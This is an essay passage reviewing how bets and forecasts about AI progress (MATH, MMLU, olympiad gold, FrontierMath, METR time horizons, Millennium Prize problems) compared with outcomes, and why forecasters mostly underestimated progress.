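The dishwashing robot was the only prediction Barnett still thought fundamentally right. Settling it required a credible published demonstration with failure rates and timings, and nobody had produced one by the deadline. He was more critical of his Tesla prediction. He had meant to require human-level driving but had not worked out what that meant in numbers, and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. The milestone was still unmet. Crash statistics for supervised cars could not settle it, because they leave out the errors that the supervising driver prevents. Readers had also asked why only Tesla counted when a competitor such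 as Waymo might reach the milestone first.

On a strict count, AI had reached two of the seven milestones by 1 January 2026, MATH and the olympiad. That was the minimum for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the 2026 bet, and it decided the 2030 bet as well. If an arbiter had rejected every MATH score because of contamination, they could have won the 2026 bet on the technicality that Barnett had not wanted to rely on. Barnett forecast the outcome correctly when he conceded, but the margin was much narrower than people assumed in 2023.

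### Did the bet answer the fire-alarm post?

Several readers complained that the bet did not contradict the claim that prompted it. The post had put the chance of dangerous AI at more than 30%, but the bet was worth taking only for someone who gave two milestones more than a 50% chance by 2026, or more than 75% by 2030. Someone could therefore agree with the post and still sensibly decline both versions.

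Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave 30% to dangerous AI should give the milestones a much higher probability. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The fire-alarm post's writer disagreed, arguing that a system with extraordinary skill at writing software might become dangerous even if it understood the physical world little better than 2022 models did, so driving and handling dishes would be poor warning signs. The record to the deadline fits this objection better than Barnett's expectation, since AI won gold at the olympiad before it had passed either of the physical tests, but it does not show that the system the writer feared was close.

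Other readers said Barnett and Besiroglu seemed to have short timelines themselves, since they would bet only at even odds that two such milestones would not be reached by 2026. Barnett denied this, pointing again to the gap between benchmark scores and economic effects.

The stakes were also unattractive to people who expected fast AI progress. Anyone who expects a catastrophe before 2030 has little use for money in 2030. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to the taker if AI advances fast enough for them to win. To break even, they then need a 67% chance of winning the 2026 bet instead of 50%, and an 86% chance of winning the 2030 bet instead of 75%. The return was poor even for someone certain to win, since Helm-Burger had to risk $1,500 to gain $500 over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year.

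Readers suggested copying a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Caplan paid at the start and Yudkowsky would pay him back with winnings if the world survived to 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts to shorten the wait. Helm-Burger wasn't worried about any of this. He said the sum was too small to affect his plans, and that he was betting on frightening progress towards a catastrophe rather than on the catastrophe itself. The lack of other takers is therefore weak evidence about what people on LessWrong believed.

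### Marcus's offer to Musk

Less than two months later a better-known sceptic proposed a bet with a higher bar. After Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 at even stakes. Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, had worked out five tests with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and Musk would win if AI passed at least three of them in 2029:

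- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about the same things, going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining existing libraries together
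- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Other people added money, including the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, who matched the original stake. The pool had reached $500,000 by the time Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had not replied, so unlike the LessWrong offer, this one never became a bet. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes a later offer from Marcus to Musk, with a deadline at the end of 2025. It concerned AI smarter than any human, a far more demanding standard than anything on Barnett and Besiroglu's list.

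Marcus's five tests are closer than a MATH score to what people usually mean by general intelligence. In June 2024 he also specified that a single system had to pass three of them, while Barnett and Besiroglu would have counted successes by different systems. But his tests have no pass marks, so two people who watched the same AI discuss a film could disagree about whether it had passed, and with no bet in place there is no arbiter.

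The code and proof tests were still undecided at the end of 2024, so *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) included both in a new bet. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took the more optimistic side. Two years later, the cooking test is still unmet because no robot has shown that it can cook competently in whatever kitchen it is put in. The code test is also unmet by the usual meanings of "reliably" and "bug-free", although AI systems now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines.

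The case for a pass is much stronger on films, novels and proofs. The leading general-purpose models can discuss the plot and motives of a long novel or a film, and they can turn research-level proofs into code that a computer checks. A lenient judge could pass one model on all three, which would have won Musk the bet three years early, but a strict judge could fail it for misreading one subtle scene or failing to convert one obscure proof. More broadly, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus co-wrote, finds no evidence that AI has met the original standards for AGI.

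## How far off were forecasts of benchmark scores?

When people forecast a specific score for a specific date, the result shows how far off they were, which the outcome of a bet does not. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2021, including paid forecasters, AI researchers and a standing panel of experts. Most of their forecasts were too low, but the size of the error varied greatly with who was forecasting and when.

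### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would achieve by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The others tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos and whether it could classify small photographs altered to fool it.

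The forecasters were furthest off on MATH. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper point out in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. Google's Minerva then scored 50.3%. The forecast for MMLU was eleven points too low. The other two forecasts were much closer. AI scored 75.3% on the videos, against a forecast of 73.0%, and 66.6% on the altered photographs, against a forecast of 70.4%. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected only on the photographs.

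Timing exaggerated the miss on MATH. Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the same people's forecasts for later years were also far too low. Their median for June 2023 was 21%, and the result was 69.6%. Their median for June 2025 was 52%, a level that AI had almost reached three years early. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%, 45 points above the forecast.

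Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, also underestimated progress on MATH, even though they worked without the contest's limit on spread or its low stakes. Each benchmark in the contest had a prize pool of $5,000 to cover all four years, so the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety about $2,500 and let them enter any distribution they liked. Their forecast of the MATH record for 2026 put 50.3%, the score AI reached in June 2022, at about the 75th percentile, which gave AI roughly one chance in four of beating that score by 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 by how high the Hypermind forecasts were, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower.

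In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. The record score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since early 2021, and another year at that rate would take it to 85%. On other benchmarks, though, progress had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers could still make, such as a better way of choosing among many sampled answers, and estimated how many points each might add. This method also gave 71%. He then adjusted slightly towards the Metaculus community's forecast and settled on a median of 73%. The result was 69.6%, about three points lower.

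For MMLU he noticed that the two best models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A single model with both strengths would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 6.7 points

and so score about 74.2% without any new idea. Steinhardt's median was 82%, about four points below GPT-4's eventual score. The Hypermind median at the time was only 72.5%, less than developers could have expected from combining two models they already had. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to revise their answers, and could have read Steinhardt's post, but the result still landed far outside their distribution. They did better on MATH, where the result was within their range.

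In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He guessed that, of the roughly 18 points gained on MATH, 8 came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 from a larger model, 4 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and 2 from more training text, with 1 point lost because the new model had less specialised mathematical training. He had anticipated most of these factors, but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text too. He also ranked everyone who had made comparable forecasts, placing the Metaculus community slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last.

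Two results are not many, but the Metaculus forecasts for later years support the view that people learned a lot from one bad surprise. In July 2022 the community's median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. That was about 9 points too low, while the forecasters who had answered before Minerva were 45 points too low.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments on many subjects, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to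 forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Three of them were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts had given the results a probability of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY. The superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, respectively.

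For a test score, such a figure has to cover a range of results, presumably every score at or above the one AI achieved. If so, the QuALITY result fell at about the experts' 57th percentile, close to their median forecast, and the MATH and MMLU results fell between their 75th and 80th percentiles, which is high but not extreme. The superforecasters did worse, with the MATH and MMLU results both falling above their 90th percentile.

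The olympiad result surprised both groups. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. The experts' figure was close to the upper limit of Christiano's estimate and about half the lower limit of Yudkowsky's.

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The questions were not independent, so those numbers overstate how far off the forecasts were by a good deal, but they show that the superforecasters' errors were larger and consistently in the same direction.

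Part of the experts' advantage may have come from timing. Many participants submitted their opening forecasts at about the time Minerva came out in June 2022, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have been more likely to know about it. In the opening stage, the superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of scoring above 55% on MATH in 2024, which was not much better than Minerva had already done. They had raised their forecasts by the final stage, but these were still below the experts'.

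The experts instead made their distributions too narrow. Their final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost identical to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but they put the 95th percentile at 95% and he put it at 97.5%. In August 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, who had seen GPT-4, gave a 30% chance that the 2024 record on MMLU would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

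Debate did not always make forecasts more accurate. The experts and superforecasters also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. Readers of Cotra and Piper's article noticed that the experts had started much higher and come down during the discussions, while the superforecasters had moved up only a little. By 2025, Grok 4's training run had already cost more than $180 million. Cotra had expected a billion-dollar run by then, which was probably too high.

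Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, so their errors on AI do not seem to come from a general pessimism about technology. For example, domain experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

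### Surveys of AI researchers

Few people who build AI systems enter forecasting tournaments, so the main evidence of what they expected comes from surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. She asked researchers about very advanced AI and also when AI would be able to do specific tasks. Progress in games and robotics was slower than researchers predicted in the 2016 survey, while progress in language and programming was faster.

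Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The milestones included writing an essay for a high-school history class and answering easily looked-up factual questions better than an expert would. The researchers surveyed expected both to take years, but Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months. Unlike MATH, these milestones have no pass mark, so the exact size of the error depends on what grade the essay needs, but by any reasonable standard the milestones were reached much sooner than forecast. The researchers also answered after PaLM and Chinchilla had shown what larger and better-trained language models could do.

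A year later many more researchers took part. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Taken together, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to:

- build a payment-processing website from scratch without help
- write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician
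- download a large language model and fine-tune it without help

As of December 2026, AI coding agents can do both software tasks, at least a year before the forecast date. The song is harder to settle because the answer depends on the listener. Even if all three count, a median forecast that was a year or two too late is a modest error, much smaller than the errors of 2022.

The researchers expected more distant milestones much sooner in the second survey than in the first. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date by which they gave even odds that AI could fully automate all human occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Well-calibrated forecasters should change their forecasts in response to news, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. A 13-year shift in a single year therefore suggests that the intervening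 news, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, surprised the researchers. Differences between the two surveys' respondents could also explain some of the change.

### The expert panel

These surveys were too infrequent to show how expectations keep up with new models. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel new questions roughly every month. The panel's 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For a quantity such as a test score, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The institute defines the median expert's forecast as the median of the experts' 50th percentiles.

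**FrontierMath.** The opening survey asked the panel to forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The record was then 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and 23% of them expected at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues count as saturation.

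Epoch AI put the record at 40.7% at the end of 2025. In about half a year, AI had made 39% of the progress that the median expert expected over five and a half years. If scores had kept rising at that pace, they would have passed 75% in the autumn of 2026. The question stays open until 2030, but AI systems have since solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so it would be very surprising if they stayed below 75% on exercises meant for students.

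**Difficult programming problems.** The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, became outdated even faster. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

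A reader of that report objected that the 33% came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. This is a good reason not to read too much into the jump. Still, a 95% confidence interval for five successes in 15 is about 15% to 58%, and even the lower end is above the forecast for 2026.

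**The Millennium Prize problems.** In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts of when AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. The 277 experts on the panel who answered in August and September 2025 gave a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter of them putting the chance at 50% or higher and another quarter at 10% or lower.

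The optimists pointed to AI's olympiad gold medals and to a statement from DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because people can check the answers. Sceptics thought these problems needed new concepts, while AI could only apply known techniques. One mathematician contrasted an olympiad question, which a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon, with problems that can take a whole career. In June of that year, the president of the Clay Institute had said AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

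A proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI came in November 2026, only 14 months after the survey. OpenAI had released an AI proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem in October. The optimists were right about the mathematics, and the sceptics were wrong in their main argument that this kind of AI could not produce a deep enough proof.

The sceptics may still be right about 2027 on a technicality. The Clay Institute requires at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize, so nobody can receive one for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028. If the panel's question depends on the prize, it could resolve "no" for 2027 and "yes" for 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter wording. It requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so the result also depends on how much people contributed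 to the proof and how long referees take. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance before 2030.

**Time horizons.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

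The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December meant doubling about every seven months, which was not obviously too slow. But on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts therefore allowed for only about 10% more growth in almost eight months. By December, leading models regularly completed software work that would take a skilled person a full day. That is a looser standard than METR's 80% success rate, but 3.4 hours still looks clearly too low.

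The same experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Together with their forecast for 2026, that implies the horizon would double only about every three years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling about every 20 months. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress.

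People who follow AI full time made similar errors that year. In mid-January 2026 Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon for the year, and by early March she thought her figure was clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. During the summer's run of AI proofs she decided that this prediction had failed too, but when she looked more closely she found the case less clear, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

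The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. For yes-or-no questions, the gap between forecast and outcome is a Brier score. For panel questions still open at the time of the latest score, it is the share of the expected gain that AI had already made.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Hypermind, 2021: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |
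| Hypermind, 2021: MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 97.3% on the 500-problem sample | 45 points too low |
| Steinhardt, 2022: MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 3 points too high |
| Steinhardt, 2022: MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% | 4 points too low |
| Tournament, 2022: probability of the MATH result | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | It happened | Result at about their 79th and 91st percentiles |
| Tournament, 2022: probability of the MMLU result | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | It happened | Result at about their 75th and 93rd percentiles |
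| Tournament, 2022: olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, July 2025 | Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 |
| AI researchers, 2022: high-school history essay | Years away | Within months | Years too late |
| Expert panel, 2025: FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 40.7% by the end of 2025 | 39% of the gain in about a tenth of the time |
| Expert panel, 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
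| Expert panel, 2025: AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% | Yes, November 2026, if the Riemann proof counts | Brier score of 0.64 |
| Expert panel, 2026: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | 84% of the gain with almost eight months left |

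## Why did forecasters expect too little?

Few forecasters record their reasons. Most of the recorded explanations come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked each team to write up its arguments, and the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, in which a few dozen people explained their answers. These and what some forecasters wrote after seeing the results suggest seven reasons why forecasts were too low. Several could affect the same forecast, and the reason a forecaster gave may not be the one that determined their number. Some forecasters also gave ranges that were too narrow, which made their errors look more extreme.

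### Steady progress looks slow at first

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. One way to allow for this is to track the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, the score follows an S-curve like the ones Finnveden fitted to GPT-3. For example, if the score is now 7% and the log-odds rise by 1.5 a year, the score will be about 25% after one year, 60% after two and 87% after three.

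| Time | Log-odds | Score | Gain over the year | Forecast that repeats the previous year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | −4.09 | 1.7% | | |
| Now | −2.59 | 7% | 5 points | |
| In 1 year | −1.09 | 25% | 18 points | 12% |
| In 2 years | 0.41 | 60% | 35 points | 43% |
| In 3 years | 1.91 | 87% | 27 points | 95% |
| In 4 years | 3.41 | 97% | 10 points | 114% |

Progress never speeds up in this example, but someone who expects each year's gain to repeat will guess 13 points too low for next year and 17 points too low for the year after. Near the top of the curve, the same assumption produces forecasts that are too high, and eventually above the maximum possible score.

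The 2021 paper that introduced MATH drew a pessimistic conclusion from very low scores. The best model scored about 7%. Cotra and Piper quote the paper in Planned Obsolescence as saying that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that, if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. But gains in percentage points look small when scores are that low. Going from 3.5% to 7% adds only 3.5 points, yet it is about the same gain in log-odds as going from 50% to 67%.

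Between early 2021 and 2025, the log-odds on MATH rose by roughly 1.5 a year on average, but in jumps. Nobody could have calculated that average in August 2021, when the record was a single low score. The S-curve was therefore a reason to give a wide range rather than a high number. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed after their introduction. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In hindsight, the reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance.

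Some people in the tournament (XPT) used S-curves to argue for later dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes a team that warned against extending trend lines, because early results don't show where the curve will bend. But the bend may also come later than expected.

### Judging a test by its description

People tend to assume that a test that sounds hard for humans will be hard for AI. Barnett made this mistake with MATH until he read the problems. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that at least one person called the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do, and Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about this too. The human results seemed to support this view, since the computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%.

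The same kind of reasoning appeared in the 2025 survey. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the rationales and found that some forecasters stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. OSWorld tests simple computer work, such as adding page numbers to a document. People with low forecasts argued that it required visual skills that language models lacked. A model can do much of it without using a graphical interface, though few people probably knew that at the time.

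Failing to look closely at a test makes forecasts less accurate, but not always too low. A description can also make a test sound too easy. Epoch's analyst expected AI to score clearly above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but the result was 40.7%. The difficulty levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, some people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, even though they could have worked out that maximum from the survey's notes.

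### Expecting little to change

Most of the dramatic events people worry about do not happen in any given year, so forecasters usually do well by starting from the present and adjusting slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants with two simple rules on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. One rule assumed no change and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions, unlike those about AI benchmark scores, concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

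In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, says many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this understandable, because anyone who had followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, and an industry seldom switches quickly from overstating its progress to understating it. Other superforecasters remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted.

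One forecasting team explained in its rationale that some members were projecting from the impressive models of the past year or two, while others gave more weight to decades of failed predictions. Another team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

Discussion may have reinforced the superforecasters' caution. Hadshar reports that the spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among domain experts grew by 35%. A reader of Planned Obsolescence saw groupthink in the superforecasters' spending forecasts. But people can also converge because they have shared good arguments, and the 35% figure is based on answers from only nine domain experts.

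These arguments were about when AI would match people in general, and someone who thinks AI is overhyped may still expect its test scores to rise. The superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030, even though they disagreed about the risks of AI. The superforecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they seem to have been sceptical of AI in particular, because of its history, rather than of change in general.

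### Underestimating training budgets

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) found that people with low forecasts multiplied current costs by a modest factor. People with higher forecasts considered how much technology companies could afford and expected spending to grow quickly towards that limit. One team thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. A third argument was that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla.

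The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI released the model less than five months after the tournament closed, so the company had probably spent most of that money before the forecasters submitted their final answers. The question covered unreleased models, but the forecasters did not highlight in their rationales the possibility that one had already cost more than $35 million.

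The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years, though researchers had recently estimated that it was doubling about every six months. One team rejected an older trend because it would have taken the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. That was a good reason to expect slower growth, but not growth as slow as the superforecasters' medians imply.

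Underestimates of spending probably contributed more to forecasters' errors about later years than to the misses of 2022. Chinchilla raised the record on MMLU by more than seven points with the same compute budget as its predecessor, so a forecaster who had predicted compute correctly could still have missed the gain. Steinhardt attributed only about 5 of the 18 points gained on MATH over the following year to a larger model.

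### New ways of training and prompting

Minerva is the best example of developers raising a score by finding better methods. Google built it by training PaLM further on web pages and papers containing mathematics. Google then used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked solutions so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. Finally, it used majority voting, in which the model generates many solutions to each problem and the most common final answer counts as its answer.

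Voting works because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes usually lead to different ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 35% of its attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. With a few hundred attempts, the correct answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if the model makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, the wrong answer will win.

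Voting raised Minerva's score on MATH by almost 17 points, while the largest version scored only about 7 points higher than one with a ninth as many parameters. Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions in August and September 2021, before chain-of-thought prompting became common. They had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but Minerva would have scored about 33% even without voting.

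Forecasters can also underestimate a model they have used themselves. In the comments on *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett said that before ChatGPT came out, he had tried to get GPT-3 to produce dialogue, but its replies were often incoherent or superficial. ChatGPT convinced him that he had been bad at finding prompts and had underrated what good prompting or fine-tuning could achieve.

The next big surprise came in late 2024 from reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI announced o3, a model trained this way, while the survey for 2025 was still open. The best score rose from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath, and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems.

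Because of this timing, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* could compare forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, according to Epoch AI. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts and their outcomes, one forecaster had also expected too little, wrongly predicting that language models would fail to write a 20-word sequence with a specified pattern of repeated words. The forecaster blamed the error on underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models".

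Forecasters can allow for future inventions without predicting them. A long trend in scores already includes the gains from earlier inventions, and forecasters can also list likely improvements, as Steinhardt did for MATH in 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* notes that most of the improvements he listed happened. Researchers found a better way than voting to choose among solutions, which added about 10 points, but the result didn't count because they had trained on data the forecasting rules didn't allow.

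Many forecasters in the tournament had this kind of evidence and discounted it. They forecast how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed to train an image classifier. Most assumed that progress would slow, so extending the past rate gave forecasts above the median. The superforecasters' medians implied that the compute requirement would halve every 1.6 years, whereas Epoch later estimated from historical data that it had been halving every nine months.

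### Out-of-date starting scores

A forecaster can predict growth correctly and still be wrong because the starting figure is too old. In a tournament question about the price of computing power, for example, five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, so they predicted future prices that were higher than those already available. The problem was noted in one of the written rationales, but the forecasts still counted.

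In the 2025 survey, some people based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on the old record of 55%, because the organisers did not update the reference scores until several weeks after the survey opened. A participant in Hypermind's contest suspected that showing even correct, current scores encouraged less informed forecasters to stay too close to them.

The survey's question about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shows roughly how much an old starting figure can matter. The organisers supplied a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the supplied figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, and the actual total was $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the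 error. Old figures had even less influence on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high even though some people started from 55%.

### Developers aim at the tests

When developers care about a benchmark, its scores can rise faster than AI improves in general. SWE-bench Verified is often the first result Anthropic reports when it announces a model, and Epoch AI says some people's job is to raise scores on it. The paper that set the 2023 record on MATH also focused on mathematics. A forecaster who considers only general progress will miss this extra effort.

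Many forecasters overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores on Cybench, because they thought a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. On a different question, which required one system to pass four specific tests, a tournament team doubted that anyone would try to build a system with exactly those abilities. The team also thought that winning Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, might not be a priority. It is sensible to expect slower progress on a test that developers have stopped caring about.

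Forecasters who take developers' efforts into account can also expect too much. Some survey respondents cited those efforts as a reason for high forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast of 88% was seven points above the result. Special effort doesn't explain the low forecasts for MMLU in 2023 either. GPT-4 set that year's record with the standard five examples and no additional training for the test, and Steinhardt concluded that the gains came mainly from scaling up.

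### Ranges that are too narrow

A narrow range doesn't lower the median, but it makes a moderate error look like an event the forecaster had almost ruled out. Ranges in the first Hypermind contest were too narrow partly because the website limited how wide they could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% range would have included the result. The limit mattered much less on MATH. Lifland had not used the widest distribution available, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even on a more flexible site.

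The 2025 survey shows that forecasters don't always make this mistake. Respondents could give 80% ranges, and between 127 and 149 of them gave valid ones for each benchmark. On average, about 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, close to the intended 80%. The share varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and was only 58% for revenue. Giving a range was optional, so the people who did may have been better calibrated than the rest.

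Narrow ranges also can't explain why forecasts were too low. If the medians had been unbiased, slow progress would have surprised people as often as fast progress.

### Which mistakes do forecasters stop making?

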